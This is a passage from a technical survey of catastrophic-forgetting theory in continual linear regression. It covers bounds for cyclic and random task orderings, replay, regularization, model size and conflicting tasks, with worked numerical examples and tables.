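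For ten tasks and 10,000 stages, the upper bound that doesn't depend on dimension equals 1 and guarantees nothing, while the lower bound is about 0.00015. Swartworth, Kong and colleagues narrowed this gap in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting* (2023) with an upper bound of order T³/k in any dimension. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.1 in the same example and still a factor of T above the lower bound. Schliserman and Koren credit Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) with tight bounds for the cyclic Kaczmarz method.

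The lower bound comes from a cycle that moves back and forth through the tasks, so that consecutive tasks are always similar and every step is small. Evron and colleagues simulated this with 128 tasks in two dimensions. When they drew the tasks at random instead, forgetting fell faster because consecutive tasks were often dissimilar.

### Random orderings

A random ordering draws each task uniformly from the collection, so a task can come up more than once. The bounds then apply to expected forgetting over these draws. The 2022 paper gives a bound of 9(d − r)/k after k stages, where r is now the average rank. This bound still depends on the dimension but no longer on the number of tasks. If the average task leaves a million dimensions undetermined, the bound after 10,000 stages is 900, although forgetting can never exceed 1.

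In 2025, to remove the dependence on dimension, Evron and colleagues connected the problem to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method that updates a model from a few examples at a time. They proved that training on a whole task until it converges has the same effect as a single SGD step on a different loss, namely half the squared distance from the parameters to the task's solutions. This holds for tasks of any rank, while earlier theorists knew it only for tasks with one example.

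Earlier work on SGD was extensive, but it mostly covered smaller steps or the average of all the models produced during training. The average is easy to bound because the squared steps add up to at most 1, and in expectation each one is at least as large as the loss on a randomly drawn task. The expected loss, averaged over the k stages, is therefore at most 1/k. But continual learning is about the last model, whose loss could be higher than that average.

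For the last model, Evron and colleagues obtained a bound of order k^(−1/4) that holds in any dimension. They also reduced the factor d − r in the older bound to its square root. With a million undetermined dimensions and 10,000 stages, the second bound limits forgetting to about 0.3 in the units of the 2022 paper. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues improved the dimension-free rate to k^(−1/2) in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) and asked whether this rate was the best possible.

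In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong's *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* reached a convergence rate of k^(−3/4). They reduced the problem to an elementary inequality, which ChatGPT then proved for the exponent 3/4. They also showed that their method cannot give an exponent above about 0.753.

Two months later they had the optimal rate of 1/k. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) attributes this result entirely to two AI models. When Dereziński and Dong asked for a complete solution, ChatGPT Pro answered after 93 minutes that the problem was open. Gemini Deep Think gave the rate as 1/k and reduced the question to an inequality resembling known results in functional analysis, but it justified the inequality with a theorem that was not in the paper it cited. They gave the inequality to ChatGPT, which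 proved it, and then verified the proof themselves.

The proof uses the fact that removing any one task from a random sequence of k + 1 independently drawn tasks leaves a sequence with the same distribution as a random sequence of k tasks. The expected fall in squared distance from stage k to stage k + 1 therefore equals the expected average effect of removing one task from the longer sequence. ChatGPT's argument shows that, for any sequence, these k + 1 effects add up to at most 3 when w* has length at most 1, so their average is at most 3/(k + 1). The expected fall is also an upper limit on the expected loss after k stages, so that loss is at most 3/(k + 1).

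In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren proved the same rate using the same deletion idea. They replaced the complex analysis in ChatGPT's proof with standard tools from convex optimization, and their proof also covers larger SGD steps.

| Date | Work | Dependence on k | Value at k = 10,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Evron and colleagues | (d − r)/k | 0.1 if d − r = 1,000 |
| 2025 | Evron and colleagues | k^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
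| 2025 | Attia and colleagues | k^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| April 2026 | Dereziński and Dong | k^(−3/4) | 0.001 |
| June 2026 | Dereziński and Dong | 1/k | 0.0001 |
| October 2026 | Schliserman and Koren | 1/k | 0.0001 |

No bound for random orderings can fall faster than 1/k, because two tasks at the worst angle for a given k, copied to fill the collection, cause forgetting on the order of 1/k.

The constants in these bounds matter in practice. Attia and colleagues' bound is 13/√k, or 0.13 at 10,000 stages. Schliserman and Koren also convert their bound on the loss over the whole collection into a bound on forgetting, which is 20/k in the units of the 2022 paper. After 10,000 stages it guarantees forgetting below 0.002, but for fewer than 20 stages it is greater than 1, so it gives no protection to a model that goes through safety training and a handful of fine-tuning runs. All these bounds limit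 an average over tasks, so the loss on one important task can be much higher.

Classification is harder to bound than regression. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, so the solutions to a task form a region with flat sides instead of a line or plane. If training moves the model to the nearest point of that region, as it does under weak regularization, Schliserman and Koren's bound gains a factor of log²(ek) and a larger constant. The bound is still above 1 at 10,000 stages and is about 0.06 in the 2022 units at a million stages.

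### Random order without repetition

In all of these random orderings, tasks can recur, so the protection might have come from repetition. Evron and colleagues (2025) removed repetition by shuffling T tasks and training on each exactly once. They proved that expected forgetting is at most of order T^(−1/4), and also at most of order (d − r)/T. This was the first proof that random order alone, without repetition, prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences.

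Attia and colleagues' bound of 13/√k also applies to a shuffled single pass. For the 7,200 tasks that caused forgetting of 0.97 in the opponent's order, it guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.15. The true figure is far lower because a shuffled sequence moves the model from the huddle to one of the 120 other tasks about once every 60 stages, and each move out and back removes roughly two-thirds of the squared distance to w*, on average. The deletion argument behind the 1/k rate relies on independent draws, so it doesn't carry over directly to a shuffled pass.

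Surprisingly, only the random ordering has a guarantee that holds for all jointly solvable tasks, even though the greedy ordering also uses each task once and takes larger steps. An opponent who knows that the ordering is greedy can work out which task comes next and design the collection of tasks accordingly. If the order is random, the opponent has to choose the tasks before the order is drawn. The guarantee disappears if the opponent can also choose the order, because the harmful order is one of the possible shuffles.

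### Regularization and replay

The results so far assume that the model fits each new task completely. Practitioners often add a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters, which stops the model partway to the new task's solutions. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues analyzed this penalty for random orderings in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025). A penalty of fixed, well-chosen strength gives a rate of log(k)/k, and one that grows over the sequence gives the optimal rate, 1/k. No one proved the optimal rate for training without a penalty until a year later. The growing penalty reduces the effect of each new task, so a late task can't pull the model far from what it has learned.

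Another common remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the data for the new one. If the replayed examples cover everything in the old task, the model can't forget it. If they cover only part of it, replay can cause more forgetting than no replay at all.

Take a model with three parameters. Task 1 has the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with the correct output 1, and training on it from zero gives the parameters (1, 1, 0). Task 2 has the input (3, 1, 1) and the correct output 5, so w* = (1, 1, 1) solves both tasks. After task 1, the model outputs 4 on task 2. The table shows the results of training on task 2 with different examples from task 1 mixed in.

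| Replayed from task 1 | Parameters after training | Loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.27, 1.09, 0.09) | 0.083 |
| First example | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Second example | (1.3, 1, 0.1) | 0.09 |
| Both examples | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

Replaying the first example triples the forgetting. Without replay, the model corrects its output on task 2 mostly through the first parameter, where the input is 3 and a small change has a large effect on the output. Replaying the first example fixes that parameter at 1, so the model has to make larger changes to the other two, and half of the correction carries over to the example that was not replayed. Replay removes the direction that the new task largely shares with the old one and leaves two directions at 45 degrees, the worst angle for two tasks.

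In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (2025), Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues proved that for some pairs of linear regression tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, even when the labels contain no noise. They observed similar behavior in neural networks.

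## What model size does to forgetting

None of the worst-case bounds improves as a model gets more parameters, but in experiments larger models often forget less. In *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, Goldfarb and Hand (2023) trained small neural networks on ten tasks, each made by shuffling the pixels of the MNIST images of handwritten digits in a different random way. They varied the width of the networks' two hidden layers from 400 to 3,600 units. Average accuracy on the tasks seen so far dropped as training went on, but it dropped less in wider networks. Widening alone achieved a significant fraction of the gain from Synaptic Intelligence and Elastic Weight Consolidation, two methods that penalize changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks.

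This is because these tasks are randomly related to each other, and random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. The argument is about averages, so it's compatible with worst-case bounds that don't depend on model size.

### Random tasks in a large space

Let p be the number of parameters (d in the earlier formulas) and n the number of examples in each task. Suppose task 2's inputs span n random directions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector along any p perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the axes are randomly oriented, each squared coordinate averages 1/p, so the n axes that span task 2's inputs account for n/p of the squared length on average. This holds for every direction that task 1 uses, so the squared cosines of the principal angles between the tasks also average n/p.

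With 100 examples per task and 200 parameters, the average squared cosine is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. With 10,000 parameters, it falls to 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, and even the smallest of the 100 angles is typically 78 or 79 degrees. Training on task 2 then barely changes the outputs on task 1.

Goldfarb and Hand turned this into a theorem about two tasks. In their model, a few hidden features determine the correct output for each example, without noise. The learner sees only p observed features, which are mixtures of the hidden ones plus random noise. Images are similar in that they have many pixels, but a few underlying factors determine what they show. To make task 2, they apply one random rotation of the p-dimensional space to all of task 1's inputs and keep the outputs. They chose rotations over shuffles because a random rotation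 sends any set of directions to a random set, which makes the mathematics easier.

They measure the test error on task 1, meaning the expected squared error on new examples, before and after training on task 2. The theorem requires at least as many examples as hidden features, at least 17 parameters per example, and observed features that are not too noisy. With high probability, training on task 2 then raises the test error on task 1 by at most about

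66 · √(n/p)

times the error of an untrained model. (A second term, for the noise in the observed features, is usually much smaller.) The square root appears because the proof limits the rise by the length of a projection, and it is the squared length that shrinks as n/p.

The constant is so large that the bound falls below the untrained model's error only with more than 4,356 parameters per example. Goldfarb and Hand also simulated the model with 20 hidden features, 100 examples and up to 2,000 parameters, and the rise in error shrank steadily as they added parameters. At 2,000 parameters the theorem still allows a rise of almost 15 times the untrained error, so it establishes the trend but gives only a loose limit on the size of the rise.

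A small rise in error is no achievement if the model never learned task 1. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, closed this gap. They proved that with q hidden features and at least 20 parameters per example, the error on task 1 after both tasks is at most

72 · √(q/n) + 96 · √(n/p)

times the untrained error, again with high probability. More parameters shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only with more examples per hidden feature.

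Shuffled images are also an easy test. Goldfarb and Hand acknowledge the criticism that shuffled images give a best case for real problems, and that networks of this kind hardly forget when they learn only two shuffles. Real tasks usually have more in common than shuffled-image tasks do.

### Similarity and size together

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) allows for tasks that have something in common. Its rotation affects only a randomly chosen part of the space, which covers a share α of the p dimensions. The tasks are identical when α = 0, and α = 1 gives the full random rotation. The first task can have any inputs of rank r, and both tasks require the same outputs.

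They calculate the loss on task 1 after training on task 2, scaled so that an untrained model's loss is at most 1. They average this over random rotations and then take the worst first dataset. They call the result "worst-case expected forgetting", but it is an average as far as the relation between the tasks is concerned. With β = 1 − r/p, it equals

α · [2 + β(α³ − 6α² + 11α − 8) + β²(−5α³ + 22α² − 30α + 12) + β³(5α³ − 18α² + 20α − 6)],

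apart from a correction of order 1/p. The table gives some values of this formula.

| Share of dimensions rotated (α) | r/p = 0.01 | r/p = 0.1 | r/p = 0.5 | r/p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2 |

In the first column, where the model has 100 parameters for every direction the data use, forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity. In the other three columns, forgetting keeps rising as the tasks become less similar, so ten parameters per direction are not enough to produce the peak.

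As r/p goes to zero, the formula reduces to α²(1 − α)². A single example shows why. The rotation leaves a share 1 − α of the input's squared length where it was and turns the rest into a nearly perpendicular direction, so the cosine between the old and new inputs is 1 − α. If both tasks require the output 1, the model outputs 1 − α on task 2 before training on it. Training then raises that output by α. A share 1 − α of this increase carries over to task 1, so the error there is α(1 − α).

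The loss peaks at 0.0625 when α = 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The worst angle for two jointly solvable tasks was 45 degrees when an opponent could also choose the outputs, but here the outputs have to match. Adding parameters removes forgetting only when the tasks are entirely unrelated, in which case the loss falls roughly in proportion to r/p. With half the dimensions rotated, going from 10 to 100 parameters per direction leaves the loss at 0.061.

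At the other extreme, where r = p, the model can only just fit the data, and the formula reduces to 2α. Each task has exactly one solution, and task 2's solution is a rotated copy of task 1's. The rotation moves a share α of the solution's squared length to a nearly perpendicular direction, so the squared distance between the two solutions is 2α. After a full rotation (α = 1), the loss is 2, twice that of an untrained model.

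This seems to contradict the result of Evron and colleagues that intermediate angles cause the most forgetting. Goldfarb and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that the rotation is random. A random direction is on average 45 degrees from a given one in a plane but close to 90 degrees in a very large space, so a full rotation produces the worst angle in a small model and a harmless one in a large model. This explanation works when p is about twice r, but it can't explain the last column of the table, where both tasks use every direction and all the principal angles are 0. These tasks have different unique solutions, so they conflict, and the 2022 theorem doesn't apply.

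Goldfarb and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks by shuffling only a central square of each MNIST image. With 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, out of 28. Those squares cover 33% to 73% of the image, a range that includes the theory's peak at one half, although the margins of these images are mostly blank. With 20 units per layer, the peak was less pronounced, and a partial shuffle caused about as much forgetting as a full one.

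### Noisy labels and the scale of the data

How strongly each task's inputs vary also affects how much a large model forgets. Ding, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Forgetting in Continual Learning with Linear Regression*, found that, given enough data, forgetting tends to be greater when the tasks with larger covariance eigenvalues, whose inputs vary more along their main directions, come later. In the projection model the scale of the inputs makes no difference, because training always runs until the task fits exactly. Ding and colleagues instead study gradient descent with a chosen step size, and find that a suitable one reduces forgetting in models with either more or fewer parameters than examples. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, say that Ding and colleagues' main proof implicitly assumes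 that the covariance matrices commute. This means the tasks' inputs vary along the same set of axes, which excludes tasks whose main directions are at 45 degrees to each other.

The other feature is label noise, which Karpel and colleagues study themselves. In the simplest version of their setup, one teacher (a hidden parameter vector) generates the correct outputs for every task, and they add random noise of variance v to those outputs. The inputs are random in all p directions, with variance 1. Karpel and colleagues measure the squared distance from the trained model to the teacher, which determines the test error.

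Without regularization, each task that the model fits exactly also makes it fit that task's noise. As the number of tasks grows, the squared distance approaches

p · v / (p − n − 1).

With 100 examples per task, this limit is about 2v for 200 parameters and 1.01v for 10,000. The limit never falls below v, however large the model is, so the expected test error is eventually at least twice the unavoidable noise. A larger model takes longer to approach its limit. After two tasks, noise has contributed about 1.5v to the squared distance in the smaller model and 0.02v in the larger one.

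But the larger model also learns slowly. Its first 100 examples reduce its squared distance from the teacher by only 1%, so it has little to forget. Goldfarb and colleagues similarly objected that, with enough parameters, the model in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023), which allows a different teacher for each task, does no better than an untrained one. Goldfarb and Hand avoid this problem by assuming a few hidden features, which a large model can learn from relatively few examples.

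Penalizing movement away from the previous parameters can remove the noise floor. A strong penalty limits each task's influence, so the final model reflects many tasks and their noise largely averages out. Karpel and colleagues prove that the best fixed strength grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks T, as T/ln T. In their tests on 500 MNIST images with 20% of the training labels flipped at random, the best strength roughly followed this rule for both a linear model and a small neural network. For a sequence of 1,000 tasks, they suggest tuning the penalty on 10 tasks and multiplying it by 100.

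In Karpel and colleagues' analysis, the best penalty strength is zero when there is no noise and only one teacher. Levinstein and colleagues, who studied the same penalty in the worst case, had recommended a strength of about ln T for this situation. The two results are compatible because Karpel and colleagues calculate the average error over random inputs, where the penalty only slows learning if there is no noise. Levinstein and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for every set of jointly solvable tasks in random order, and they did not show that their strength was the best.

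Stopping early works about as well as a penalty. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, analyzed gradient descent with a fixed number of steps per task. If the step size shrinks as ln T/T, where T is the number of tasks, the error nearly matches that of the best penalty, including in models with fewer parameters than examples. The rule fails when the teacher changes periodically, because the best step size then stays well above zero however many tasks there are.

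### When someone chooses the second task

All the results in which greater model size reduces forgetting average over how the second task is oriented relative to the first. Goldfarb and colleagues let an opponent pick the first dataset, but a random rotation determines the second. In safety training, by contrast, the developer has already fixed the first task, and whoever fine-tunes the model picks the second.

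An opponent who picks task 2 needs only two dimensions to cause as much forgetting as a single later task can. Suppose a model has a million parameters. Task 1 has the input (1, 0, 0, …, 0) and the correct output 0. Task 2 has the input (0.71, 0.71, 0, …, 0) and the correct output 0.71. The parameters (0, 1, 0, …, 0) solve both tasks. After task 1, all the parameters are still zero, and training on task 2 changes them to (0.5, 0.5, 0, …, 0). The loss on task 1 is now 0.25, the most that a single later task can cause. The other 999,998 parameters stay at zero because both tasks' inputs are zero there.

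Two random tasks almost never form such a pair. In 100 dimensions, the chance that two random directions are within 45 degrees of each other is less than one in a quadrillion. Average-case analysis can reasonably leave out an event that rare, but someone who knows task 1's inputs can construct the second task directly.

If any sequence of jointly solvable tasks makes a small model forget, the same padding of inputs with zeros gives a sequence that makes a larger model forget exactly as much. Worst-case forgetting therefore can't fall as the number of parameters grows. More parameters can even help the opponent, since some constructions, such as the one that defeats a single greedy pass, need many dimensions.

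Lack of information would limit an opponent more than model size does. Suppose task 1 uses n random directions and the opponent has to choose task 2's inputs without knowing those directions. Whatever n directions the opponent picks, the squared cosines average n/p, so the tasks are nearly perpendicular in a large model. This protection depends on keeping task 1's directions secret, which is hard for a language model because anyone can write requests that resemble the ones in its safety training.

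## When two tasks demand opposite answers

The worst-case guarantees so far all assume that at least one setting of the parameters solves every task. Someone who chooses the second task can violate that assumption. If task 1 requires the output 1 on some input and task 2 requires −1 on the same input, no model of any size can satisfy both, and fitting task 2 means undoing what the model learned from task 1 on that input. Allowing such conflicts changes which pairs of tasks are dangerous. It also requires a precise definition of "dissimilar", which theorists use in several senses.

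### Three kinds of dissimilarity

Two tasks can have different inputs, which the principal angles measure. They can also require different outputs for the same inputs, or their best parameters can be far apart. Theoretical models usually measure this last difference as the squared distance between the two tasks' teachers.

A two-parameter example is enough to distinguish these properties. Suppose task 1 has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 1, so the shortest parameter vector that solves it is (1, 0). The table lists three possible second tasks.

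| Task 2 | Angle between inputs | Squared distance between shortest solutions | Can one model fit both tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 1), output 1 | 90° | 2 | Yes, with parameters (1, 1) |
| Input (1, 0), output 0.5 | 0° | 0.25 | No |
| Input (1, 0), output −1 | 0° | 4 | No |

The task with the input (0, 1) has a distant solution but causes no conflict, because the model can change its second parameter without affecting its output on task 1. The task that requires 0.5 does conflict with task 1, even though its solution is nearby. Two tasks conflict in a linear model exactly when some direction lies in the span of each task's inputs and the tasks require different outputs for it, so at least one principal angle between the spans must be 0. The distance between the tasks' best parameters reliably indicates conflict only if each task has a single best setting, as it does when a linear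 model has fewer parameters than examples.

The task in the last row is an opposed task: it has the same inputs as task 1 and the opposite outputs.

### Turning a compatible task into an opposed one

We can adapt the two-dimensional example from the jointly solvable case by giving task 2 the opposite teacher, (−1, 0). Task 2 still has the input (cos t, sin t), but its correct output is now −cos t. Task 1 is unchanged, with the input (1, 0) and the correct output 1.

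Training on task 1 moves the model from the origin to (1, 0). There it outputs cos t on task 2, which is off by 2 cos t. The smallest correction takes the parameters to

(1 − 2 cos² t, −2 sin t cos t).

The output on task 1 is now 1 − 2 cos² t instead of 1, so the squared error is 4 cos⁴ t.

| Angle t | Squared error on task 1 | Length of the shortest joint solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | no joint solution |
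| 10° | 3.76 | 11.4 |
| 30° | 2.25 | 3.6 |
| 45° | 1 | 2.2 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |

An untrained model outputs 0 and has an error of 1. At any angle below 45 degrees, the model is therefore worse at task 1 after both tasks than it was before any training. Shared inputs, which were harmless for jointly solvable tasks, are now the worst case. The step on task 2 has length 2 cos t, and a fraction cos t of it lies along task 1's input. Both factors grow as the inputs align, so Doan and colleagues' warning about aligned tasks is correct here.

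These two tasks strictly conflict only at 0 degrees. At any other angle t, their solution lines cross at (1, −2 cot t), a point that moves off to infinity as t shrinks. Evron and colleagues bound the error after a single later task by a quarter of the squared length of the joint solution. At 10 degrees the bound is about 32, while the actual error is 3.76. The bound is therefore of little use for nearly opposed tasks, even though they still have a joint solution.

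Repeating the tasks helps only if they are not directly opposed, and it helps slowly if they nearly are. When training alternates between the two tasks, the error on task 1 after k stages, with k even, is 4 cos^(2k) t. At 45 degrees, the error drops below 0.01 after 10 stages. At 10 degrees, this takes 196 stages. At 0 degrees, where the tasks are directly opposed, the error is 4 every time the model finishes task 2.

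An opposed task with many examples has the same effect on all of them. If the correct outputs on task 1 are y, a model that fits the opposed task outputs −y on the same inputs. Its loss on task 1 is ‖2y‖² = 4‖y‖², four times the loss of a model that always outputs 0. This is true of any model, linear or not, with any number of parameters, because the loss depends only on the outputs.

### A floor for every training method

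The same reasoning limits what any method can achieve, including methods that try to preserve task 1. Let a and b be the outputs that the two tasks require on the same inputs, and let z be the outputs the model gives. Expanding the squares shows that

‖z − a‖² + ‖z − b‖² = 2 ‖z − (a + b)/2‖² + ½ ‖a − b‖².

The first term on the right can't be negative, so the two losses always add up to at least half the squared distance between the targets. This bound holds however the model arrived at z. Replay, penalties, a different optimizer or a larger network can move the loss from one task to the other, but they can't reduce the total below it.

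For an opposed task, b = −a and the floor is 2‖a‖². The model reaches this floor only by outputting 0 on every input, as it did before any training. An output of 0 is halfway between the two targets. Training on the tasks one after the other gives a loss of 0 on task 2 and 4‖a‖² on task 1, so the total loss is twice the floor.

A compromise that favors one task has a higher total loss than an even one. By the triangle inequality, the square roots of the two losses add up to at least ‖a − b‖. If the targets are 1 and −1 and the developer keeps the loss on task 1 at 0.04, the loss on task 2 must be at least (2 − 0.2)² = 3.24.

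The combined loss of a yes-or-no classifier has a similar lower bound. If one task labels an example yes, the other labels it no, and the classifier gives probability p to yes, the logarithmic losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p). Their sum is smallest at p = ½, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Unlike the squared error, the loss on the old label grows without limit as the classifier becomes certain of the new one.

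The floor applies only when the model receives identical inputs for both tasks. If each input carries a label that identifies the task, or if each task has its own output layer, a model can give both answers. The floor also covers only the shared inputs, so two tasks that disagree on a tenth of their examples can still agree on the rest. Some conflicts exist only for linear models. Suppose task 1 requires the output 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and task 2 requires 0 on (1, 1). A linear model that solves task 1 must output 2 on (1, 1), but a neural network can fit all three examples.

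### Opposite teachers with random inputs

An opposite teacher causes much less forgetting when the two tasks' inputs are unrelated. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* gives an exact formula for this case. Each of T tasks has its own teacher and n examples. The inputs are independent Gaussian vectors in p dimensions, where p is at least n + 2. The loss on a task is the squared distance from the model to the task's teacher, which equals the expected squared error on new examples without noise. Forgetting is how much this loss rises after the model has learned the task, averaged over every task but the last.

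Let r = 1 − n/p, the share of the space that one task's inputs leave untouched. Write w_i* for the teacher of task i and σ² for the variance of the label noise. Expected forgetting is then

1/(T − 1) · Σ_(i<T) [ (r^T − r^i) ‖w_i*‖² + Σ_(j>i) c_ij ‖w_i* − w_j*‖² + (r^i − r^T) · pσ²/(p − n − 1) ],

where c_ij = (1 − r)(r^(T−i) − r^(j−i) + r^(T−j)).

The first term is negative, because later tasks with the same teacher continue to teach the model about task i. The second measures disagreement between teachers, and the third comes from fitting the noise in later tasks. With two tasks and no noise, the formula reduces to

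(1 − r) · (‖w_2* − w_1*‖² − r ‖w_1*‖²).

This shorter version follows because training on a task replaces the model's components along n random directions with the teacher's and leaves the others alone. For a teacher of length 1, the squared distance to teacher 1 starts at 1 and falls to r after task 1. Training on task 2 then matches the model to teacher 2 along a share 1 − r of the directions and leaves it unchanged along the remaining share r. The new squared distance to teacher 1 is therefore (1 − r)D + r² on average, where D is the squared distance between the teachers. Subtracting r, the squared distance before task 2, gives the formula.

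If the teachers are opposite and have length 1, D is 4. With ten parameters per example, n/p = 0.1 and r = 0.9. The loss on task 1 falls from 1 to 0.9 when the model learns task 1, then rises to 1.21 when it learns task 2. Forgetting is 0.31, about three times the 0.1 improvement from learning task 1, and the model is worse at task 1 than before any training.

| Teachers | n/p = 0.01 | n/p = 0.1 | n/p = 0.5 |
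|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Perpendicular | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Opposite | 0.03 | 0.31 | 1.75 |

When there are more examples than parameters, the model recovers each teacher in turn, up to noise. Forgetting then equals D, which is 4 for opposite teachers.

The figure of 0.31 is much smaller than the 4 of an opposed task mainly because task 2's inputs are fresh random draws, which in a large model are nearly perpendicular to task 1's. With n/p = 0.1 and a large p, the average squared error on task 1's own training examples rises from 0 to only about 0.16. If task 2 reused task 1's inputs, that error would rise to 4, but the distance to the teacher would rise by only 0.4 instead of 0.31, because most of that distance lies in directions that neither task's data cover. The rise in distance can therefore be small even when the model gets every one of its original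 examples wrong.

The formula also shows that the last task has the most influence on the final model, because each later task erases a share n/p of what came before. Suppose nine tasks have the same teacher, one has the opposite teacher, and n/p = 0.1. The final loss on each of the nine is 0.50 if the odd task comes first and 0.75 if it comes last. When all teachers have the same length, the order with the lowest average final loss starts with the task whose teacher is furthest from the others.

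The orders can rank differently when measured by forgetting. The paper proves that average forgetting is lowest when a single odd task comes somewhere between second place and the middle of the sequence. For four or six tasks split evenly between two teachers, the best order alternates between them. In a sequence of four tasks, making the first two less similar can reduce forgetting, but by the paper's formula, only when the model has fewer than about 2.6 parameters per example. This reduction comes partly from how forgetting is defined. When task 1 disagrees with task 2, the model is worse at task 2 immediately after learning it, so it has less to forget.

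One of the paper's experiments includes a task very close to an opposed one. In task 1, a convolutional network learned to classify whether a handwritten digit was between 0 and 4. Task 2 was the same but used another set of digits. When the two sets had no digits in common, task 2 required the opposite answer for every image. The network forgot less when the sets shared more digits.

The paper connects this result to the observation that intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting. It argues that tasks with opposed teachers share features, so they count as more similar than tasks with nothing in common. This argument can't explain the peak in forgetting that Evron and colleagues derived, because their tasks do not conflict.

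### Overlapping inputs and separate outputs

Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, vary the inputs and the teachers separately in one linear model. Each task's inputs are nonzero only in one block of coordinates, and the two blocks are the same size and partly overlap. This setup is motivated by images of digits, where a 3 and an 8 share more inked pixels than a 1 and an 8 do. Teacher similarity is measured by q, the cosine of the angle between the two teachers. The model forgets least when the inputs overlap little and the teachers agree.

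After long training, the model has teacher 2's weights on the shared coordinates and keeps teacher 1's weights on those that only task 1 uses. If the teachers' similarity is spread evenly over the coordinates, the remaining error on task 1 is proportional to the overlap times 1 − q. The error is zero if either factor is zero, and for a given overlap it is twice as large for opposite teachers as for perpendicular ones. Each coordinate is either shared or not, so all the principal angles are 0 or 90 degrees. Jointly solvable tasks with these inputs would therefore cause no forgetting, which means that all the lasting error on task 1 comes from conflict between the teachers on the shared coordinates.

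Asanuma and colleagues also describe an "overshoot", in which the error on task 1 rises sharply early in task 2 and then partly recovers as training continues. This can happen even when the teachers are identical. Each update uses one example and moves the weights along that example's whole input. While the weights for the coordinates new to task 2 are still wrong, these updates also disturb the shared weights, which were already right. Later updates restore them. Stopping training on a new task early could therefore leave the model worse at the old one than longer training would, provided the tasks don't conflict much.

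The model in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* also has two teachers, but it avoids conflict between them. It is a network with one hidden layer that gets a new output layer for each task and keeps the old one. Its smallest version has two hidden units and each teacher has one, so it can represent both. The paper varies the overlap between the teachers' hidden weights only from 0 to 1. Negative values would add nothing, because the hidden units are symmetric and the output layer can cancel a change of sign. An opposite teacher, which is the worst case for a model with a single output, is therefore among the mildest cases here, as easy to accommodate as an identical teacher.

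In the paper's example, one task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the other is to tell digits up to 4 from larger ones. The same features could serve both tasks because each has its own output layer, with its own weights. If the tasks shared a single output, with "odd" and "up to 4" both counting as yes, they would contradict each other on six of the ten digits (0, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9).

In simulations with wide hidden layers, the paper varied the similarity of the features and of the output weights independently. Identical tasks caused the least forgetting in the long run, but the temporary peak in forgetting was lowest when the features were perpendicular and the output weights identical. For a given total of the two similarities, forgetting was worst when they were about equal. These results describe interference between tasks that a network can represent together and don't predict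 what happens when the network can't represent both.

### When a penalty on movement fails

Since conflict makes some loss unavoidable, a developer may want to control which task it falls on. One way is to add an L2 penalty of μ times the squared distance from the previous parameters. For the opposed task with one parameter and targets 1 and −1, the penalized solution is w = (μ − 1)/(μ + 1). The table shows the losses for several values of μ.

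| Penalty μ | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The square roots of the losses add up to 2 in every row, the lowest total the triangle inequality allows. No method can do better than the penalty in this example, and the penalty's strength only determines how that total is split between the tasks.

With more parameters, sequential training can fail even when the tasks don't conflict. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, prove this for "extremely dissimilar" tasks that are assumed to share an optimal parameter vector. The tasks differ in how strongly the inputs vary along each direction. Training on both datasets at once would solve both tasks.

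The example has two relevant directions, n examples per task and label noise of variance 1. The mean squared size of the inputs along each direction is as follows.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1/n² |
| Task 2 | 1/n | 1/n |

Task 1's data give an accurate estimate of the first parameter, and its loss is sensitive to errors in that parameter. Task 2's data give a poor estimate, with an error variance of about 1, so refitting the parameter on task 2 raises the loss on task 1 by about 1, however large n is. Preventing this requires a penalty well above 1/n.

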